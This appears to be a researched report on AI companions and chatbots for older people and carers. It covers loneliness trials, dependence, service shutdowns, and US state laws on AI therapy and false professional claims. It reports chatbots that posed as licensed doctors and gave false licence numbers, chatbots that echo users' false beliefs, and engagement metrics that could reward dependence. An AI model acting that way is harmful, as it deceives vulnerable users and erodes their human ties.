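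Lin Mei, a care worker in the city, ends her shifts by charging devices and reconnecting the ones that have failed. When the robot alerts her that a resident has missed her medicine, she has usually noticed already. "Sometimes I feel like I am helping the machine," she says. Wright saw the same kind of work at Sakura, and it is still needed now that the robots can hold a conversation.

A scheme in Tianjin is closer to New York's because its users live at home. China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026) reports that 30% of the 22,000 older residents on one road have a desktop robot that takes spoken requests for meals and other services. The operator's chairman says each carer can now support 120 to 150 people, up from 20 to 30.

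In a 40-hour week, a carer responsible for 25 people has 96 minutes for each, while one responsible for 135 has less than 18. Much of the time saved probably comes from handing over phone calls to arrange lunches and appointments, which software can do well. But for someone who lives alone, a carer's call about lunch may also be the only conversation that day. If the robot takes the lunch order, the scheme ought to check whether anyone still phones that person.

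### Trials of companions and chatbots

Most studies of loneliness and talking machines either have no comparison group or have participants much younger than ElliQ's users. The table shows the main results.

| Study | People | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's ElliQ survey | 107 older adults | Nobody | 95% said it helped |
| Satake and colleagues | Ten studies of older adults, average age about 78 | The same people beforehand | Mild to moderate fall |
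| Gou and colleagues | Three trials, average ages about 79 to 85 | People without the system | No clear effect |
| Trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 people | People playing word games | No overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, average age 40 | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Higher among heavier users |
| Chen and colleagues | 427 people aged 60 or over | People who don't use AI for company | Lower among users |

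Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, pooled studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots. Loneliness fell by 0.35 on a standardised scale, but this figure measures only the change within the group that had the technology. People often join a study when they feel particularly low, and they get visits and attention from researchers, so some would have improved without the technology.

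*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials. Three of these, with about 200 people in total, measured loneliness. The average result favoured the technology, but the margin of error ran from an enormous benefit to a large harm, so these trials don't show whether the technology eases loneliness or worsens it. Seven trials measured depression and found a small improvement. Programmes built around mental exercises had more consistent effects than those meant to provide company, which suggests that activity may matter as much as conversation.

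Older people in these studies mostly used systems that were poor at conversation by present standards. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model, the technology behind current chatbots. A companion that can follow a long story about a person's marriage might comfort them more than those systems did, and might also be harder to give up.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment with a modern chatbot. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked.

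In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so the chatbot may not be the cause. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

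The randomised comparisons are more reliable, and the differences were small. For the same time spent using it, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent, which is some evidence against the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

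Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day. More than a third were married, and about half had full-time jobs. ElliQ's users in New York were decades older, many lived alone, and they interacted with it about 30 times a day.

A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

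In the newest study of older people, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. The users were less lonely than the non-users, and the gap was more than twice as large among people with few human ties as among those with many. But among users, those who depended more on the AI emotionally were lonelier.

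Both results come from a single survey, so cause and effect could be reversed in either. Very lonely people may lack the energy to try a chatbot, which would make users look better off by comparison. People who are still lonely after trying one may rely on it more. The pattern still fits the common-sense view that an AI companion helps most when people have the least company, and that needing it badly is a bad sign.

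### How company can turn into dependence

Chen and colleagues measured dependence partly by asking whether people were upset when the system was unavailable and whether they found it hard to limit their use. Several features of a talking companion could make someone more dependent on it.

A talking companion is always available. One user, Elicati, chatted with her companion, ElliQ, every morning when she woke and again before her soap opera at half past twelve. A daughter with a job could not keep that up for long. This availability is a comfort to a widow awake at three in the morning, but it can also remove her reasons to ring a friend the next day. Friends are busy, and they want her to listen to their troubles too. Thalia Porteny, an ethicist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the worst outcome would be people who no longer wanted to see their friends and missed the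 reciprocity of human company.

Chatbots also tend to match their users' mood and echo their beliefs, even false ones, according to research that Fang and colleagues cite. Suppose a widower says that his son hasn't phoned because he doesn't care about him. A system that agreed would seem supportive, but the widower would be less likely to call his son. A good friend might remind him that the son has a new baby. ElliQ did something similar during a reporter's visit, when Perez said that she felt blue because her friends lived far away. It sympathised, then suggested a video call and said that she might plan a visit some day.

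A company's measure of success can encourage dependence without anyone intending it. Broadbent and colleagues write that the "trust" between ElliQ and its user can be judged by how often, how regularly and how deeply she talks to it, and about how many different things. If a woman who talks to ElliQ 30 times a day joins a choir and then talks to it only ten times a day, trust has fallen by this measure. An algorithm that learned to maximise such a score would favour suggestions that keep her at home.

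Nobody outside the company can tell whether ElliQ's algorithm works like that. The OpenAI and MIT trial shows that design affects use, since people given the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day in conversation and those given text spent 4.4. The buyer may not correct the problem either. A state agency that has to defend its budget will naturally quote high usage figures, and a woman who joins a choir and talks to the device less lowers those figures.

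The evidence that AI companions displace human contact is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is consistent with displacement, but people also turn to AI companions after their friends have drifted away or died. The 21-day trial found no effect on relationships, but it may have been too short to detect one. More than half of surveyed ElliQ users said it helped them connect with others. If it does, one reason may be that it offers to place video calls, which website chatbots usually don't.

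### When the service closes

A talking companion works only as long as a company runs it, unlike a soft toy, which its owner can keep for life. Jibo, a device that looks much like ElliQ, appeared in 2014 as the "first social robot for the home". It attracted a small, devoted following but shut down a few years later.

ElliQ's users in New York depend on both its maker, Intuition Robotics, and the state budget. If the company failed or the state funding ended, hundreds of people could lose ElliQ on the same day, including widows who got through their first year alone with its help. Software updates, which come every three or four weeks, can also cause a partial loss. If one changed how ElliQ talks, Elicati might feel as though someone had replaced her friend.

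A public agency can guard against this better than a user can, because it can write conditions into the contract. It could require several months' notice before a shutdown. Since ElliQ can record people's life memories, the agency could also require that users get a copy. And it could plan for a person to phone each user in the week after the device stops working. These precautions cost little compared with $700,000 a year, and they are much easier to agree on before the agency hands out the first device.

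The agency could also find out in advance who would take the loss badly by switching the device off for a day, with the user's agreement, and asking her afterwards how it went. Boredom is little cause for worry. But if she was frightened or, like Ito without her robotic seal, wouldn't eat, she needs more human support now, while the device is still working.

### Care and enfeeblement

Some critics think that even a companion that is never shut down could harm people by weakening their own abilities. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) makes this argument about advanced AI in general. It begins with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's fear that people will hand so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people will lose the capacity to care, by which he means the capacity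 to find that things matter and to act accordingly.

Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Rousse holds that a good caregiver supports the other person's ability to act for herself rather than aiming at a fixed outcome. That includes her ability to care about things, because without it she would have no reason to act. This ability consists of skills that fade without practice, and an AI system that gives people whatever they ask for removes the occasions for practice. Rousse calls this catering and wants designers to aim for caring instead.

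He names four skills. The examples in the table are invented, and apply them to an older woman who lives alone.

| Skill | A companion that caters | A companion that cares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being open to something new that matters | Offers her favourite quiz whenever she is quiet | Mentions a local choir and leaves her to wonder about it |
| Putting a vague concern into words | Writes a message to her son for her | Asks what is bothering her until she can tell him herself |
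| Committing to something without guarantees | Advises against the choir in case she falls | Helps her work out how to get there and back |
| Making and keeping promises with others | Cancels lunch with a friend on her behalf | Reminds her to ring the friend |

*From digital companionship to capability building* points out that studies of conversational AI for older people have mostly looked at comfort and company, although many older people use it to learn, make things, take part in civic life or solve everyday problems.

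Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he offers no data to show that these skills fade with the use of AI. An 84-year-old has practised them all her life, and a few months with ElliQ seem unlikely to undo that. It makes more sense to worry that she will have fewer occasions to use them. If the device fills her days, she makes fewer promises to friends, even if she still knows how to keep them. Some people also need this help. A man who can't find words after a stroke may want the message to his son written for him, and being able to send it may make him care more about his son.

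The most serious reply is that some people have no human company to displace. Before ElliQ arrived, Perez was spending weeks alone. Her friends lived too far away to visit easily, so the worry that a robot might keep her from them hardly applied. The Guangzhou survey offers limited support for this reply, since it found that the difference in loneliness associated with AI company was largest among people like her. Someone who feels a little better may also be more likely to go out.

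This reply seems right about Perez, and is a good reason not to withhold the device until society has solved loneliness. But a lack of company needn't be permanent. Perez was only in her early sixties when she got her first ElliQ, and with some help she might have made friends nearby. The ethicist Kathleen Richardson, whom Guatri interviewed, says that we should be building communities instead of machines to care for older people. We can do both, but they can compete for the same money.

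New York's programme costs about $780 a year for each device handed out. If an hour of a paid visitor's time cost $25, that would buy 31 hours a year, or about 36 minutes a week. Some people would much prefer the visitor, others would choose a device that greets them every morning, and someone just home from hospital may need both. Broadbent has called for a randomised trial in which half the participants get ElliQ and half get "something else". If the alternative were a weekly visitor, a state would learn far more from the trial than from another survey of satisfied users.

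### What to count as success

A talking companion serves its user only if its maker judges it by something she would recognise as good for her. Time spent talking doesn't meet this standard, because it rises both when she is enjoying herself and when she has nobody else to talk to. Her mood during conversations is a better measure, but it doesn't show how she is doing for the rest of the day.

A better measure would start with what each user wants. Perez wanted a cup of coffee with her friends, so someone could ask six months later whether she had had one. Another user might want to sleep better, finish a family history or have someone to say good morning to. For a user who is bedbound and has outlived everyone she knew, pleasant company may be the whole aim, and it would be unkind to mark the device down because she hasn't joined any activities.

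As well as each user's own aim, a programme should measure users' general loneliness before and after they get the device, and compare them with people who were offered something else. A person should ask the questions, not the device. The programme should also ask whom users see, whom they could confide in and who would help them if they were ill. This isn't hard to do, since the survey in Guangzhou used a short standard questionnaire for it. But none of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed had a validated measure of isolation, so researchers could report that people felt less lonely without knowing whether they were seeing other people.

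These measures are for judging the product, and it would be risky to make them the software's target. A device rewarded for every call to a relative might nag a user to ring her daughter four times a day until the daughter stopped answering. Human contact is good for the user when she and the other person both want it, and the device can't make that happen by itself. It can suggest a call, accept a refusal, and let her use it less without trying to draw her back.

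## Laws on AI acting as therapist or nurse

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has reserved therapy for licensed people since August 2025. ElliQ can respond sympathetically to a widow who says she feels sad, but its maker could be fined up to $10,000 for offering the device in Illinois as a treatment for her depression. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six other states with bans by November 2026: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Other laws let a machine give emotional support but restrict what it may be presented as.

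### What Illinois forbids

The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Nobody may provide or advertise these services to the public, online or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts them. Licensed professionals under the Act include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses.

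These professionals may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, draft messages about practical arrangements, write up therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find services to refer a client to. It may also draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. It may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, talk with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. The professional remains responsible for everything the system produces.

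Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, the professional must tell the client in writing, explain what the tool is for, and get written agreement. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, and the client can withdraw their agreement later. These rules are stricter than what social workers in Dumfries and Galloway do before they record a visit.

The ban on detecting mental states may go too far. Suppose a note-taking tool could warn a therapist that a client has sounded more hopeless at each of the last six sessions. On a strict reading, the Act forbids this warning, even though it allows the tool to transcribe the words the warning would be based on. A therapist with a full caseload might welcome the warning, and she could check it against her own impression.

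The state's licensing department investigates when someone complains. Its head, Mario Treto, said he would look at "the letter of the law" but declined to discuss specific examples, according to the Daily Herald. Companies therefore had to guess where the limits were, and the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois, as Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports. No fine seems to have been reported so far. Complaints are also an unreliable way to discover harm from AI therapy, because someone whom a chatbot has talked out of seeking help is unlikely to report it. Many complaints will probably come instead from relatives, or from therapists who don't want to compete with software.

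Some developers may only need to change their wording. The Act exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy* advises developers not to market a tool as therapy unless a licensed professional will supervise its use. The Act's definition of therapy is broad enough to cover almost any chatbot that tries to cheer someone up, but if the department applied it that way, it would have to act against every general-purpose chatbot that consoles its users.

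### The Therabot trial

The evidence that a chatbot can treat people comes mainly from Therabot, a text-based system built at Dartmouth College. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

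After four weeks, people with Therabot had improved more than those on the waiting list in all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Landes, in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, gives a fall of up to 51% in symptoms of depression. Participants also said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional, as Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports. (Dartmouth puts the size of the trial at 106 people, which is probably the number who got the chatbot.)

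The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list rather than a human therapist, so it can't show that Therabot is as good as one. But a waiting list is a reasonable comparison for someone who has no therapist, and The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care* reports that nearly 75% of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment. The comparison probably makes the chatbot look somewhat better than it is, because people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. People who answer an online advertisement may also take to a chatbot more readily than most.

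A trial of this size is much less informative about rare harms. Suppose a chatbot handled a suicidal crisis badly for one user in 500. Among 106 users, the chance of seeing no such case would be (499/500)¹⁰⁶, or about 81%. If a million people used the system, about 2,000 would get a dangerous response. So good average results alone don't justify releasing a therapy chatbot without further checks.

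### People who have no therapist

Whether the Illinois ban protects someone depends largely on what she would do without the banned product. If she would see a therapist, the ban may keep her from settling for something worse. If she would get no help, the trial suggests that the ban harms her. She may also turn to a general or companion chatbot, which nobody has tested as a treatment. Heinz and his colleagues warn that companion chatbots can be very engaging but aren't trained or evaluated for treating clinical symptoms. A ban that removes products sold as therapy but leaves general and companion chatbots available could push people towards the riskier option.

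This matters most where therapists are scarce. Reed Smith's *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill* reports that a significant shortage in California has led more people to use AI for therapy.

Joy Alafia, who heads the association of California's marriage and family therapists, says that these chatbots can miss emotional cues, make psychotic episodes worse, or offer validation where a person needs guidance (press release, Office of Senator Steve Padilla). Developers could test for all three faults, and some products may have them more than others. But the Illinois Act doesn't let anyone sell a chatbot as therapy, even if it passes such tests. Sharkey and Sharkey want robots used by vulnerable people to be regulated like medicines. A similar system for chatbots would allow products that pass testing to be sold and monitor them for rare harms after release.

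A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a narrow exemption for academic medical centres to study AI therapy if an ethics board approved, the centre monitored conversations in real time, and licensed professionals could step in. One stated reason is better access for underserved people, but the bill would allow AI only as an addition to professional services. Most Therabot users in the trial had no other treatment, so researchers in Illinois could repeat it only by also giving those people a professional. They would then learn little about how the chatbot helps people who can't get one.

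IDFPR, the Illinois licensing department, also said the law would protect the jobs of thousands of behavioural health providers. Therapists don't lose clients when people who couldn't have found a therapist use a chatbot. But a health insurer might offer members a chatbot first and make it harder for them to see a therapist. Illinois's ban prevents this, but so could a narrower rule requiring any insurer that offers a chatbot to keep paying for therapists on the same terms as before.

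California's legislature passed a similar ban, Senate Bill 903, by 40 votes to none in the Senate and 74 to one in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026)). The bill would have forbidden anyone to offer therapy through a companion chatbot and limited licensed professionals to much the same uses of AI as Illinois does, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the National Union of Healthcare Workers and associations of psychologists and therapists among the bill's sponsors, and the California Hospital Association and the telehealth company Teladoc among its opponents.

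### False licences

A law can also target the claim to be a professional. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that offers advice and narrates its own expression softening "with compassion", with a disclaimer in smaller type that it is AI.

In Pennsylvania, a state task force began looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and in May 2026 the state sued the role-playing site Character.AI. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that a journalist tried five other services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI). Chatbots on all five claimed to be licensed to practise medicine in the state and gave a false licence number when prompted.

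In some of these tests, the journalist had created the doctor by typing in a description. A user who does that knows that the character is invented, much as Tom knows that Paro is a machine. But the licence number is a claim about the real world, and someone who asks for it may be checking whether she can rely on the advice about her chest pain. The chatbot should then drop the role and tell her that it has no licence.

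A ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed is easier to defend than a ban on AI therapy, since nobody needs a false licence number to get help. It is also easier to enforce, because an investigator can ask the chatbot for its licence and save the answer. But it doesn't improve the advice, and a chatbot that says it is an AI can still tell a man with chest pain to lie down and wait.

### Calling a machine a nurse

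The Illinois Act covers only therapy, so it wouldn't apply to most of what nurses do. Suppose a hospital buys software that phones a man each day after his hip operation, introduces itself as his nurse, and asks about his pain and whether he has taken his blood thinner. The hospital could reasonably argue that no nurse has time to make these calls, so he would otherwise go home with a leaflet and a number to ring.

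That is a good reason for the calls, but not for the title "nurse". People trust nurses partly because nurses are trained and can lose their licence. If the man thinks he has told a nurse about the ache in his calf, he may not ring the ward, even though the ache could be caused by a blood clot. A state that reserved the title for people would prevent that false belief and still allow the calls.

Calling the software something other than a nurse would not settle who reads a patient's answers, or how soon. Nor would it stop the hospital from treating the software's calls as a reason to employ fewer nurses, much as Japan lets some care homes employ fewer carers if they use sensors. Nurses could therefore still object to the software, and they would have a strong case if the hospital gave each remaining nurse more patients and also left her to deal with every alarming answer.

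Unions have also campaigned over what happens when software and staff disagree. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes new Californian limits on how far AI can override workers. Newsom also signed a law to ensure that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in patient care (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law could help a nurse who thinks a patient is sicker than his risk score suggests, but it doesn't help the man with the sore calf if no nurse hears the call.

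### Companion chatbots

States regulate companion chatbots under a separate set of laws. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app company Veisund, counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users in a crisis to help. A chatbot sold for amusement may therefore have to detect despair, which Illinois does not allow a therapist's software to do.

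Disclosure most helps people who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can become deeply attached to a machine even when they know it is one, so disclosure may not prevent dependence.

California's laws focus on children. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires monitoring and reminders when children use chatbots (Lecher, 2025, *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*). Senate Bill 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, adds independent child safety audits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

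An 84-year-old living alone with a talking AI companion has no such right under that law. Adults shouldn't face the same restrictions as children, but audits restrict only the company. A state could require audits of any companion system that a public agency gives to older people, and test how it responds to a confused person as well as to a fifteen-year-old.

None of this protects what people have told a chatbot if the company that runs it fails. Character.AI's parent company is in bankruptcy, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of its business or assets. Those assets include private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, some of them with characters that posed as therapists (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The Illinois therapy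 Act makes conversations confidential only when they are with a licensed professional, so it doesn't cover what a person tells a chatbot, even if she turned to it because she couldn't find a therapist.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Harm it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Treatment by unlicensed, untested systems | Lack of help for people with no therapist |
| Pennsylvania's action over false licences | Misplaced trust in a "doctor" | Bad advice from a chatbot that admits it is AI |
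| Companion-chatbot laws | Mistaking AI for a person; unanswered crises | Dependence that never becomes a crisis |
| California's child safety audits | Harm to children | Harm to adults, including those with dementia |
| California's protection for clinical judgement | Software that overrides a clinician | Services with no clinician involved |

### Support for dementia carers

These laws don't clearly cover much of the comfort that people want from a chatbot. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built and studied Carey, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for people who look after a relative with dementia. Such carers often have little time to see a professional, and at least one in three has clinical depression, according to research the paper cites.

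Sixteen current and former carers, recruited through online communities, tried the chatbot Carey in eight prepared scenarios, including disruptive behaviour by the person they cared for, family tension, compassion fatigue and burnout. They liked its quick replies and lack of judgement, but worried about whether its information was reliable, how well it could adapt to their circumstances, and whether people would become too emotionally dependent on it. Shi and colleagues suggest that carers might use such a chatbot briefly, late at night or between tasks, when they have nobody else to ask. The interviews can't show whether it would reduce depression, and responding to a prepared scenario is easier than using a chatbot during a real crisis.

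Suppose a daughter writes to Carey that she has just shouted at her father. Carey might reply that many carers lose their temper and that she must be exhausted. A friend from a support group could say the same without a licence, but Illinois exempts peer support only when it comes from people with lived experience. If Carey then suggests how the daughter could calm herself next time, it is offering a strategy to improve her mental health, which is close to the Act's definition of therapy. The suggestion could also count as public self-help material. Four of the paper's six authors work at the University of Illinois, so this uncertainty may affect their own work.

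How the chatbot responds if the daughter next writes that she is afraid of hurting her father matters more to her than which message counts as therapy. A rule written for a lonely user in crisis might send her the number of a suicide line, when she and her father need someone to come and sit with him that night. A chatbot for carers therefore has to protect both the carer and the person being cared for, who never writes to it. Its developer should test it on messages like hers and arrange beforehand whom it will tell her to call.

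### Care-washing

Carey could also make a carer's situation easier for others to ignore. A local authority that can't offer the daughter a weekend off might offer her a chatbot and call it support. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI calls a broader form of this problem "care-washing", in which products and publicity suggest concern for people's wellbeing but disguise conduct that serves the company.

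Green cites the language of two AI developers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January, refers to genuine care and attending to users' wellbeing. In June, OpenAI recommended helping workers displaced by AI move into human-centred jobs, particularly in care. Green asks whether such language reflects real concern or borrows the moral authority of carers, most of them women, whom society has long undervalued. She fears that governments and companies will adopt a caring tone while giving carers fewer resources.

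Employers were doing something similar long before chatbots. Oakwood, for example, promised its low-paid carers a "second paycheque" of hugs. Green's warning doesn't show that either AI company is insincere. A company may mean what it writes and still design a product that keeps people talking for too long.

She also argues that AI can't care in the human sense, because care is a relationship and machines don't feel. This is harder to reconcile with Tronto, who doesn't make feeling a condition of care and whose ethics underlies one of the projects Green describes. But the charge of care-washing doesn't depend on that claim. Even someone who thinks a machine can care should object if a company uses the word "care" to sell a product that collects a frightened person's confidences without letting her opt out.

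Green wants minimum standards that companies can be held to, and her institute is working on them with FamTech.org, an American group for technology in the care economy. Inspectors could send a chatbot the messages the daughter writes at two in the morning and check whether it directs her to someone who answers the phone, but they couldn't easily judge whether the company cares about her.
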